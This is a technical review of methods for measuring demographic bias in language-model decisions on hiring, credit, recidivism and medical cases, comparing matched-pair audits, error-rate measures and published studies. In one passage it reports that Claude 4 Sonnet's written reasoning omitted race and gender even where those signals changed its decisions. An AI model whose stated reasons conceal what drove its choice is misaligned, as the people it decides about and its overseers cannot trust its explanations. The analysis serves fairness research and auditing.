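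Li and colleagues attributed the better results that earlier papers had reported for language models largely to test sets with equal numbers of high and low earners in each group. When they moved from such a set to 512 people drawn at random, the language models' average selection gap rose by 138% and the equal opportunity difference by 50%. The base-rate identity predicts the first increase, since a balanced set removes the base-rate part of the gap. The second is harder to explain, because balancing shouldn't change how often a model recognizes high earners. It may be mostly noise. A random sample contains few high-earning women, and because the researchers ignored the sign of each gap, chance errors in either direction make the average larger.

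### Equalizing selection rates through the prompt

In *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to make the selection rates of men and women more similar without retraining the model. They chose demographic parity, which compares these rates, mainly because it doesn't require true outcomes. They used Adult, a German credit dataset, and two sets of 2018 census records from New York State, one on income and one on public health coverage.

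In one method, a language model writes a one-sentence fairness instruction, is given the resulting selection rates and tries again, for 100 rounds. In another, the prompt for each person includes examples of similar people of the same sex, labeled with the model's own earlier predictions. The researchers tried 36 combinations of the share of positive examples for women and the share for men. A woman is more likely to get a yes when her prompt includes more positive examples, so the method works much like setting separate thresholds for each group. In a third method, the model reviews 40 of its decisions at once and changes borderline ones if the selection rates differ by more than 15 percentage points.

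These results show how each measure changed. On both ratios, 1 means equality.

| Model and records | Method | Accuracy | Impact ratio | Equalized odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Adult | Chosen examples | 83% → 80% | 0.36 → 0.93 | 0.43 → 0.68 |
| Mistral 7B, health coverage | Rewritten instruction | 67% → 66% | 0.49 → 0.94 | 0.26 → 0.88 |
| Mistral 7B, New York income | Chosen examples | 76% → 76% | 0.86 → 0.99 | 0.89 → 0.59 |
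| Llama 3 8B, Adult | Rewritten instruction | 77% → 77% | 0.78 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet, Adult | Reviewed decisions | 79% → 73% | 0.50 → 0.98 | 0.57 → 0.74 |

When a model started with large gaps on both measures, the corrections usually reduced both. But on the New York income records, Mistral's error rates were already fairly similar for men and women, and equalizing the selection rates made those error rates less similar. Anyone who checked only accuracy and the impact ratio would miss this. Choosing examples had the same effect on a larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, whose equalized odds ratio on those records fell from 0.96 to 0.76.

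The review method was less reliable. It lowered Claude's accuracy on Adult by 6 points, and on the health coverage records it reduced the impact ratio of both models tested. Cherepanova and colleagues also warn that it may treat similar people differently. Simple instructions written by hand, such as telling the model to ignore sex, worked for some models but not others.

The published impact ratios are probably too optimistic, because the researchers measured parity on the test set while deciding which instructions and examples to report. For the first two methods, they looked for versions with a ratio of at least 0.9, but Mistral 7B reached only 0.55 on Adult with a rewritten instruction. The researchers don't report predictive parity or calibration, so the corrections could have made yes decisions less reliable for one sex.

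### What other corrections cost

Cruder changes to the examples can greatly reduce accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests, reversing the labels of some examples cut GPT-4o mini's racial selection gap on COMPAS from 61 to 24 percentage points, but its accuracy fell from 64% to 44%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Correcting a conventional model can also narrow one gap while widening another. On Adult, a training method that penalizes a model when its predictions reveal a person's sex cut the selection gap from 18 to 5 points and lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, but it more than doubled the equal opportunity difference, from 10 to 22 points. Another correction, weakening the link between race and the other data in COMPAS, reduced the selection gap from 29 to 8 points and the equal opportunity difference from 24 to 6, while accuracy fell only from 64.6% to 64.3%.

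A trade-off between accuracy and fairness is unavoidable only once a model is as accurate as the data allow. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes models that were more accurate than the risk tool in use and had smaller gaps in error rates between groups. Many models can be equally accurate overall but make different predictions about the same person, so it may be possible to choose a fairer one without losing accuracy.

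### Reweighting chains of reasoning

*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to reduce gaps in error rates between groups. A language model can reason about the same case many times and take a majority vote of its answers. The method gives less weight in that vote to answers that rely on stereotypes.

They first trained a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the *fairness reward model*, to recognize biased reasoning. Four Llama models wrote 255,000 reasoning steps in answer to questions from BBQ, the stereotype benchmark described earlier. GPT-4o mini marked each step as biased or unbiased, and the reward model learned to predict those marks. For each new decision, the main model writes 32 chains of reasoning, and the reward model gives every step a score between 0 and 1. Each chain's vote has a weight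 proportional to exp(r / τ), where r is the chain's average score and a smaller τ gives high-scoring chains more weight.

For example, one chain about a defendant cited reoffending rates among young black men, concluded that he was high risk and scored 0.70. Another chain about the same defendant treated race as irrelevant, concluded that he was low risk and scored 0.93. The researchers set τ to 0.2 for Llama, which makes the second chain count about 3.2 times as much as the first. They set τ to 0.01 for Mistral, which makes the second chain count about ten billion times as much, so the highest-scoring chains effectively determine the decision.

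With Llama 3.2 3B as the main model, the method reduced error-rate gaps in all three tasks they tried:

- When predicting rearrest from COMPAS records, the gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants fell by 25–75%, with no significant loss of accuracy.
- When moderating online comments that mention Christians or Muslims, the sum of the true positive and false positive gaps fell by more than 10 points from over 60, and accuracy rose by about 4 points.
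- When guessing people's occupations from short biographies, the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell by more than 20%.

A plain majority vote sometimes made the gaps worse, and instructing the model to be fair lowered accuracy a lot. For Mistral on COMPAS, the method raised accuracy by more than 10% and shrank the combined gap, but the gap in true positive rates was larger than with a plain majority vote. Hall and colleagues don't report selection gaps, predictive parity or calibration for any task. The method also requires 32 chains of reasoning for every decision.

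GPT-4o mini's marks are not very reliable. In a check of about 100 steps per person, it agreed with human annotators 75% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 88% of the time. Most steps were unbiased, so much of this agreement could be chance. GPT-4o mini scored 0.23 and the humans 0.61 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o mini tended to mark any mention of a group as biased, so a chain that mentioned a racial statistic but decided on other grounds got almost the same score (0.744) as one that used the statistic to reach its decision (0.745). The reward model also scores only the text. If a model relies on a neutral-sounding fact that is more common in one group, there may be nothing in its reasoning to penalize.

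### A vendor's comparison of hiring models

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models with Match Score, a hiring model made by the software company Eightfold. All four authors work for the company, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

They used about 10,000 pairs of real candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. Each model scored a résumé with the personal details removed, and a score at or above that model's median counted as a yes. The true outcome was whether the candidate had got an on-site interview, an offer or the job. Here are the results for Match Score and four of the language models, with the lowest impact ratio for any group:

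| Model | AUC | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Match Score was the most accurate and had the best impact ratios except on gender, where three of the language models beat it or came within a point of it. GPT-4o's low impact ratio for race comes from Native American candidates, 59% of whom got a yes, compared with 77% of Asian candidates. The margin of error on that ratio is 0.07, so it isn't clearly below the four-fifths cut-off.

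The comparison favors Match Score in several ways. Match Score had learned from past hiring data, while the language models got no examples. If recruiters saw Match Scores before choosing whom to interview, the recorded outcomes would partly reflect those scores. The median is also a lenient threshold, which about two-thirds of the candidates in most racial groups passed. An impact ratio of 0.96 at that threshold may not hold for an employer that interviews one applicant in twenty.

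Anzenberg and colleagues had recorded outcomes for every candidate but published no true positive rates by group. A low impact ratio could therefore mean that a model overlooked successful candidates in one group, or that a smaller share of that group had succeeded. The paper concludes that employers needn't choose between accuracy and fairness. Match Score did beat other models on both, but that comparison doesn't show how much accuracy, if any, Match Score would lose if its own selection rates were made more equal.

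### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender can only find out whether someone repays a loan by lending to them. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. The outcomes in the Adult dataset don't depend on a decision, since the census recorded everyone's income. But the credit records cover only customers whom a lender had already accepted.

The problem doesn't affect selection rates, which can be calculated without outcomes, but it does affect true positive rates. Suppose the organization in the award example learns only whether the winners were qualified. In group A, it knows that 400 winners were qualified, but not how many of the 500 people it rejected were. The true positive rate would be 44% (400/900) if all 500 were qualified and 100% if none were. In group B, with 240 qualified winners and 620 rejections, the rate could be anywhere from 28% to 100%. The equal opportunity difference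 could therefore exceed 50 percentage points in either direction.

Assumptions can narrow the range, but often not by much. If rejected applicants were qualified no more often than accepted applicants, the lowest possible rates would be 50% in A and 38% in B. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) confirms that the data alone can't determine measures that depend on the true outcome. One remedy is to predict rejected applicants' outcomes from those of accepted applicants with similar records. This works only if the two sets of people really are similar, and they may not be if a loan officer turned applicants down because of something they said in an interview that isn't in their records.

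Overall accuracy is uncertain for the same reason. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of defendants denied bail who wouldn't have reoffended. Detaining them was a mistake, but the mistake can't be seen in the outcome data, so the system looks more accurate than it is. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that a fairness result for approved applicants may not hold for all applicants, especially if the earlier approvals were biased. It recommends measuring fairness at least on the population the model will assess.

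### Outcomes that record a biased decision

Some outcomes are recorded for everyone because they are human decisions. In Eightfold's data, a candidate whom recruiters unfairly passed over counts as unsuccessful, so a model that recommends that candidate is marked wrong. Criminal records have a similar weakness. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* notes that a return to prison doesn't always mean a new crime.

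In the award pool, suppose 100 of the 700 people in group B recorded as unqualified are in fact qualified, and the model treats them like the rest of the 700, giving awards to 20 of them. The recorded true positive rate is still 80% in both groups. But B really has 400 qualified people, of whom 260 get an award, so its actual rate is 65%. The equal opportunity difference is therefore 15 points, although it is zero when calculated from the records.

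Suppose a better model recognizes all 100 of these people and decides about everyone else as before. Actual accuracy in group B rises from 74% to 82%, but recorded accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. B's recorded false positive rate rises from 20% to 31%, so the better model also appears to violate equalized odds.

The same error affects estimates of how much fairness requirements reduce public safety. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), many critics of these requirements accept that arrest data are biased, yet argue that meeting the requirements must make the public less safe. If they use arrest data to calculate the loss in safety, they include any cases where the model was right and the record was wrong.

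Combining recorded outcomes with expert judgment can help when outcomes are missing. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) studies a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where an outcome exists only if a call screener passes the case on. Its method uses the experts' decisions as extra labels where those decisions are consistent, and it performed best in most simulations. But experts can agree because they share a bias, which the model would then learn. Researchers can avoid both missing and biased outcomes by writing résumés themselves and deciding in advance who is qualified, but the applicants are then imaginary.

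## What does changing only the person's stated group reveal?

Changing only a person's stated group shows how much a model responds to it. Evaluators don't need a record of who is qualified, because they compare two copies of a file that differ only in the stated group and describe the same qualifications. If the woman's copy gets a yes and the man's copy gets a no, one decision must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

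A matched set also removes the conflict between measures. Whatever "qualified" means, both groups contain the same share of qualified people, so the base-rate part of the selection gap is zero. If p is that share, what remains is:

Selection gap = p × (gap in true positive rates) + (1 − p) × (gap in false positive rates)

The selection gap is therefore a weighted average of the two error-rate gaps, so the larger error-rate gap must be at least as big as the selection gap. If the selection gap on matched files is 2 points, the equalized odds difference on those files is at least 2 points, and we can conclude this without knowing the true outcomes. The difference could be higher, because the two error-rate gaps partly cancel if a model favors qualified women and unqualified men. A model that ignored the group cue entirely would satisfy independence, separation and predictive parity together.

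The gap in a real applicant pool can be quite different, because real applicants also differ in things like work history. If those differences lower women's selection rate by 10 points, a model that favors women by 2 points on matched files would still shortlist men at a rate 8 points higher than women.

### Counting matched pairs

Pairs in which both copies get the same decision add nothing to the selection gap. Only *discordant pairs*, in which the copies get different decisions, affect it. Let b be the number of pairs in which only group A's copy gets a yes, c the number in which only group B's copy does, and n the total number of pairs:

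Flip rate = (b + c) / n

Selection gap = (b − c) / n

If b and c are both 50 in a set of 1,000 pairs, the flip rate is 10% and the selection gap is zero. The swap changes 100 decisions without favoring either group overall.

Analysts use *McNemar's test* to check whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. If the swap favored neither group, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, and b and c would be about equal. The test statistic is:

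(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

If the swap favors neither group, chance pushes this number above 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

These counts miss any preference that is too weak to change a decision. Tamkin and colleagues, whose 70 decision scenarios Havinga reused, compared the log-odds of a yes instead. If the probability of a yes is 0.95 for one copy and 0.90 for the other, both copies get a yes at the usual threshold. But their log-odds differ by 0.75, the same difference as between probabilities of 0.68 and 0.50. Averaging such differences over many matched files gives a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, though it requires access to the model's probabilities. Tamkin and colleagues found that the model they tested tended to favor women and racial minorities.

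### Fourteen models as hiring managers

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (June 2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan reported a matched test of 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a name that is distinctively Black in the United States and the other a distinctively White name. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview.

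The table shows five of the models:

| Model | Only the White-coded name got a yes | Only the Black-coded name got a yes | Flip rate | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.12 points for White-coded names |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | 1.60 points for Black-coded names |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | 0.67 points for Black-coded names |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | 3.01 points for Black-coded names |
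| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | 0.16 points for Black-coded names |

GPT-3.5-turbo and GLM-5.1 changed their answers equally often, but in opposite directions. GPT-oss-120b changed five times as many answers as Gemma-4-31B but had a much smaller gap. Chance can easily explain the gap for GPT-oss-120b, where McNemar's statistic is 0.5, but not for GPT-3.5-turbo, where it is 186.

A small gap between groups can therefore hide very unstable individual decisions. GPT-oss-120b advanced only 13% of candidates, at about the same rate for both groups. Based on the published counts, roughly 45% of the candidates it advanced under one name would have been rejected under the other name in the pair.

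The flip rate alone doesn't show that race caused those changes. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested models that rank résumés by how closely they match a job posting. When they changed the names to signal a different race or gender, almost half of the top five résumés dropped out of the top five. But the rankings were sometimes just as sensitive to edits unrelated to group, such as a few typos or different line breaks. To separate the effect of the group from the effect of any edit, an auditor can also swap one White-coded name for another and count those flips.

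#### The size of the gaps

Gao and colleagues note that the 2.12-point gap in GPT-3.5-turbo is larger than the 1.6-point gap in a field experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to large US employers. Comparing the gaps in points makes the model look worse than comparing them in relative terms. GPT-3.5-turbo said yes to 91% of candidates, so White-coded names were only about 2% more likely to get a callback. In an earlier experiment in Boston and Chicago, White-coded names had a 3.2-point advantage, but employers called back so few people that this amounted to 50% more callbacks.

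GPT-3.5-turbo looks less fair when judged by its rejections. It rejected about 10% of Black-coded names and 8% of White-coded ones, so a Black-coded name raised the chance of rejection by about a quarter.

#### Models released since 2024

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model in the test from 2023 and the only one that significantly favored White-coded names. Of the other 13 models, nine favored Black-coded names by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had gaps that could be due to chance. Two of the nine results are no longer significant after correcting for testing 14 models.

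The gender results follow the same pattern. Gao and colleagues tested 13 models on 48,048 pairs of male and female candidates. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, ten of the newer models favored women, and two had no clear gap. The largest gap was 5.80 points, in Claude 3 Haiku. Because that model accepted only about a quarter of candidates, the impact ratio for men was roughly 0.79, just below the four-fifths cut-off, even though the files in each pair differed only in gender.

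Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal resulted from changes in post-training, the stage in which a developer turns a model that predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions and avoids offensive answers. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. A test would compare the same model before and after post-training, whereas these 14 models also differ in size, training data and developer. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B came from the same company four months apart, and their race gaps were 3.01 and 0.16 points. The study also included only one model from 2023, which is too few to tell whether older models in general favored White-coded names.

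The test covers a narrow way of using these models. Gao and colleagues used one prompt, which gave the employer, job title and location but didn't describe the work. They set the temperature to zero and switched off reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5 models, so the results may not apply to a hiring tool that lets the model reason first. GPT-oss-120b gave a yes decision for 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the setup may have varied between runs.

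### Real teachers and altered copies

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) compared real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas public school district with matched copies of the same files. It used the 801 applicants who had supplied both a résumé and a video interview. GPT-3.5 read each résumé and interview transcript and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

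They first calculated impact ratios for the real applicants. When only a score of 5 counted as a yes, women did better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants did better than White applicants. When a 4 also counted, White applicants did better and the gender gap almost disappeared. When a 3 counted too, all the groups did about equally well.

The ratios at the highest threshold were also imprecise because the pool had only roughly 360 Black and 310 White applicants. If a quarter of each group would normally get a 5, chance could produce an impact ratio from about 0.77 to 1.30, so an auditor with this pool couldn't reliably tell equal rates from a breach of the four-fifths rule. Even a precise ratio wouldn't show whether the model favored one group or that group had stronger applicants.

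Gaebler and colleagues then made eight copies of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, title and pronouns, replaced the applicant's college with one that gave no clue to race or gender, and removed other clues, such as a mention of a husband. The eight models they tested generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White applicants. The differences between races were smaller in Mistral's models.

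Matched files could detect these differences because they compared each applicant with the same applicant under a different stated group. The margin of error for the gap is about 2 × √(b + c) / n, where b + c is the number of decisions that flip and n is the number of pairs, so it depends mainly on how many decisions flip. With 801 pairs and a flip rate of 5.8%, the margin would be about 1.7 points. For the gap between Black and White applicants in the real pool, with a quarter of each group selected, the margin would be about 6.6 points.

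The pattern held when Gaebler and colleagues reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, told GPT-3.5 to follow anti-discrimination guidelines or replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. A later version of the audit covered 11 models. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* reports that this version found slightly higher ratings for women and minorities, often by just a few percentage points, and calls the impact ratios "too imprecise to draw strong conclusions".

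The GPT-3.5 result also makes it less certain that newer models reversed an older bias. The version that Gaebler and colleagues used in April 2024 favored women and minorities, while the version that Gao and colleagues date to May 2023 favored men and White-coded names. OpenAI may have changed the model in between, but the tasks also differed. Gaebler and colleagues had the model rate full applications, while Gao and colleagues had it answer yes or no on short profiles. Running both versions on both tasks would show whether the version or the task explains the difference.

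#### What the altered copies left out

The real applications contained clues to applicants' group beyond their names. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from these applications and recalculated the impact ratios. The ratios changed little, so any differences in the pool came mostly from other parts of the applications. The researchers could still predict applicants' race and gender fairly accurately from the redacted text. Past jobs and ways of speaking can give such clues.

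This is why they call the matched test a conservative measure. If an employer deleted every name from the files before giving them to the model, the hiring tool would pass a name-swap test perfectly but could still respond to these other clues.

### Pairs with a known better candidate

A matched set shows whether a model treats equal candidates equally, but a model that picked candidates at random would also do so on average. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tested whether models could recognize the better of two candidates. Real hiring records can't show who is better, so the study used résumés designed to make one candidate better than the other.

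The researchers started from job advertisements, mostly in technology and sales, and listed each job's required and preferred qualifications. For each job, a language model wrote a résumé with exactly the required qualifications. It then made a more qualified version by adding one to three preferred qualifications, and a less qualified one by removing one to three required ones. To create equally qualified candidates, the model reworded the same résumé, and the researchers added different signals of race and gender to each version. The models they tested compared two résumés at a time and could decline to choose.

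Castleman and colleagues measured two kinds of validity. *Criterion validity* is the share of unequal pairs in which the model picks the better candidate. *Discriminant validity* is the share of equal pairs in which it declines to choose. Discriminant validity is a stricter test than equal selection rates, because a model that always chose somebody would score zero even if it chose men and women equally often.

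These are some of the results for software engineering jobs:

| Model | Picked the better candidate | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |

A model can do well in either column for a bad reason. Llama 3.3 70B declined to choose in nearly all pairs of equal candidates, but it also declined in many pairs where one candidate was clearly better. Gemma 3 12B usually spotted the better candidate, but it also usually picked someone when the candidates were equal. In some of these cases, models gave false reasons, such as better formatting when the formatting was similar.

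Across all the main jobs, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest criterion validity, 96%. It scored about 90% when the résumés differed by a single qualification and 99% when they differed by three. GPT-4o mini scored 55% with a single difference, barely above the 50% expected from random picks. However, most models rarely chose the worse candidate. For the typical model, 93% of errors were failures to choose either candidate, and an employer could pass those cases to a human.

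The scores are probably too high, since criterion validity fell by an average of 9 points when Castleman and colleagues built software engineering pairs from real résumés posted on Reddit. The results for equal candidates also depend on the wording of the prompt. Rewording it raised Gemma 3 12B's rate of declining from 37% to 89%, but lowered the share of better candidates it recognized from 96% to 69%.

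#### Which equal candidates the models chose

When the models chose between equal candidates, they often picked women over men and Black candidates over White ones. For nurse practitioner jobs, GPT-4o mini picked the Black candidate in 42% of pairs and the White candidate in 21%, and declined to choose in the rest. For wind turbine technician jobs, it picked the woman in 49% of pairs and the man in 33%. GPT-5 picked Black and White candidates equally often for nurse practitioner jobs, each in 8% of pairs.

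The paper also reports that models favored White software engineers when they could decline to choose. That finding is unreliable because the published race figures for those jobs are identical to the gender figures, which suggests a copying error.

GPT-4o mini's 21-point gap between Black and White nurses is far larger than the 0.61 points that Gao and colleagues found for the same model. The difference in format may explain much of this. When the model evaluates one candidate at a time, the name changes the answer only if it pushes a borderline case over the threshold. Even a tiny bias can decide the result when the model chooses between two equal candidates. An employer that used the model to break ties could therefore see a much larger gap than one that used it to screen applicants one by one.

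### When the gap depends on the prompt

Most matched tests use short, artificial prompts. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether the results of such tests hold for more realistic prompts. They gave models résumés that differed in the candidate's apparent race and gender, along with instructions not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page.

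With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black candidates over White ones by 6 to 9 points, and the gap in the open model Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Removing the passages that mention diversity from Meta's page made little difference. In all the company settings tested, any gap favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gender gaps were usually smaller.

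Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the race gap, but the gap returned when the researchers told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That instruction works like a higher decision threshold, which can change a gap even if the model's underlying preference stays the same. The comparison is less clean for Claude because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the stricter instruction, so the researchers had to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead.

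In one setup, changing the demographic signal changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning for those decisions never mentioned race or gender. Someone reviewing those explanations one at a time would have found nothing wrong, but comparing the paired decisions revealed the difference in treatment.

#### A replication that found no gap

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no reliable gaps in newer models. In an earlier benchmark on charitable aid, models favored minority applicants when rating applicants one at a time, but penalized some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They fixed their main test before collecting any data, so they could not choose a comparison because its result looked striking.

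The researchers sent 40,726 requests to two open models, Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, and three commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, gave yes/no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. Three domains, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female) gave 36 planned comparisons, none of which remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the yes rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black-coded names than for White-coded names, with a margin of error from −0.5 to +0.2. Black-coded names were rated 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, about half their advantage in the charity benchmark.

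The small gap in yes/no decisions is less conclusive than it looks. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 hiring profiles, each with 10 Black-coded and 10 White-coded names. Across five models, this gives 600 decisions for each race, so a gap of 0.2 points amounts to about one decision. The name almost never changed an answer, probably because most of the 12 profiles were clear cases for each model. Gao and colleagues used thousands of job postings, and the decision changed in 2% to 15% of their pairs. Qwen3.5-397B appears in both studies, and Gao and colleagues found that it favored Black-coded names by 1.04 points. The replication might have found a similar gap with more borderline profiles. Averaging over five models can also hide a gap in one of them.

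The ranking test in hiring is stronger evidence. After adding 12,000 more ranked applications, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out a penalty against Black-coded names as large as the biggest ranking penalty in the charity benchmark. They couldn't rule out a penalty that large for lending or triage. They allowed ties, so their result doesn't show what happens when a model must rank one identical applicant above another.

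When ties were allowed, the most obvious ranking test gave no information about race. The models ranked four applications equal every time when they were identical except for names that signaled different races, and did the same when only a hobby differed. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers had to mix applications of different quality and balance the names across them to learn anything about race. The models described only 2% of these mixed requests as bias tests, and none of the requests that contained a single application.

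Balancing names across applications is easy to get wrong. In one of the study's side tests, a scheduling mistake gave Black-coded names weaker applications than White-coded names. As a result, a reworded prompt seemed to lower the ratings of Black-coded names by 0.32 points relative to White-coded ones. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared ratings of the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01 points.

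The replication by Vohra and Ravikiran may be compatible with the tests by Karvonen and Marks. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, and Karvonen and Marks also found almost no gap with prompts like these. But Vohra and Ravikiran also used newer models and didn't test them with a real company's details in the prompt, so either the prompts or the models could explain the results. An employer can't assume that a model that passes a test with a minimal prompt will also pass with the employer's own prompt.

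#### Pain treatment

Tests using medical cases have also found no clear gap in recent models, although they don't rule one out. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave 17 models, in 24 configurations, descriptions of patients in pain. Within each case, only the patient's race and sex varied. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the larger of their two studies was significant after correction, and the models' ratings of the pain itself were nearly the same for every group.

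The results for opioid decisions were less certain. In the smaller study, with four models and six cases, the data couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points between groups. The model made a much larger difference than the patient's group. The same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

### What a name tells the model

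Most of these tests signal race through a name, but some names signal race more strongly than others, and many also suggest a social class. If a model marks down a Black-coded name because it associates the name with poverty, a matched test will record a race gap without showing what caused it. *AgentFairBench* (2026), the set of test files that Vohra and Ravikiran used, describes names as a deliberately coarse stand-in for how a reader perceives someone's group, and says that its Hispanic-coded names don't isolate race.

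A model may also not associate a name with the intended group, which would make any gap look smaller. Gaebler and colleagues checked this by asking their models to state each applicant's race and gender. The answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases. Vohra and Ravikiran did not check this, so weak name recognition could partly explain their null result.

A test with only one name per group also can't separate a model's reaction to that name from its reaction to the group. Young and Matthews used two names per group in their smaller study for this reason. Gaebler and colleagues used 20, and Vohra and Ravikiran found that leaving out any one of their 40 names barely changed the results.

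More explicit cues can produce different gaps. Castleman and colleagues signaled group either through names or through awards and memberships, such as a prize from a national association of professionals from a particular group. In pairs of equally qualified candidates, the rates at which models wrongly picked someone were:

| Candidate | Name only | Award or membership |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 11% | 24% |
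| Black women | 12% | 25% |
| White women | 11% | 22% |
| White men | 10% | 14% |

The groups did almost equally well when only names were used. With explicit cues, White men did much worse than the other groups, but race and gender may not be the only reasons. An employer could reasonably see an award as an achievement, and a prize from an association for White men, unlike a prize for women engineers, would look unusual on a résumé.

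College names are another such cue. Karvonen and Marks added membership in a college alumni group to résumés without names. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White and in the same city (Georgetown or Emory). Several open models favored the candidates from the historically Black colleges, by up to 7.6 points. The colleges also differ in prestige, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

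A further experiment makes race the more likely explanation. Karvonen and Marks found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished Black from White people in a separate set of prompts, then adjusted the activity to a neutral midpoint while the model read the résumés. This greatly reduced the college gap, although they had used no information about colleges to find the pattern. The same adjustment kept the gaps in their other tests below 2.5 points.

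The direction of the gap also varies between studies. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, reviews work on names in the United States and India. One large American experiment found higher scores for women's names but lower scores for Black men's names, so a test that combined Black men and Black women could have missed the lower scores for Black men. In India, one study found that models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often. Another changed the names in interview transcripts to signal a different gender, caste or region and found no significant effect.

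## How should gaps across many groups be summarised and separated from chance?

With two groups, the selection gap is the difference between their selection rates. Three races and two genders make six groups and 15 pairs, so an analyst needs to summarise the rates in one figure and then judge how large that figure could be by chance. Even if a model is unbiased, the gap between the highest and lowest rates tends to grow by chance as the analyst adds groups.

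### Turning many rates into one number

Suppose two models each decide on 1,000 applicants from each of four groups. Model X approves 60% of groups A, B and C and 40% of group D. Model Y approves 50% of A and B and 34% of C and D.

| Summary | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest minus smallest rate | 20 points | 16 points | Y |
| Lowest impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.68 | Y |
| Average distance from the overall rate | 7.5 points | 8 points | X |
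| Worst-off group's rate | 40% | 34% | X |
| Between-group inequality index | 0.012 | 0.018 | X |

The largest gap and the lowest impact ratio depend only on the two extreme groups, so they don't reflect that Model Y leaves two groups at the bottom and Model X only one. The average distance uses all four groups. The worst-off group's rate is an approval rate, not a gap, and Model X does better on it partly because it approves more people overall (2,200 against 1,680).

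The inequality index comes from economics, where researchers use it to measure how unevenly income is spread. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, apply it to the benefits people get from a model's decisions. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, one common version of the between-group part is:

Between-group index = ½ × (the average over all people of (their group's rate / overall rate)² − 1)

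The between-group index is zero when all groups have the same rate. Total inequality is this index plus the inequality within groups between people who got a yes and people who got a no. For Model X the total is 0.41, so differences between groups account for 3.0% of it. For Model Y they account for 2.6%. Model Y therefore looks worse on the index but better on its share of the total. Speicher and colleagues also prove that a designer who minimizes only the between-group part can increase the total.

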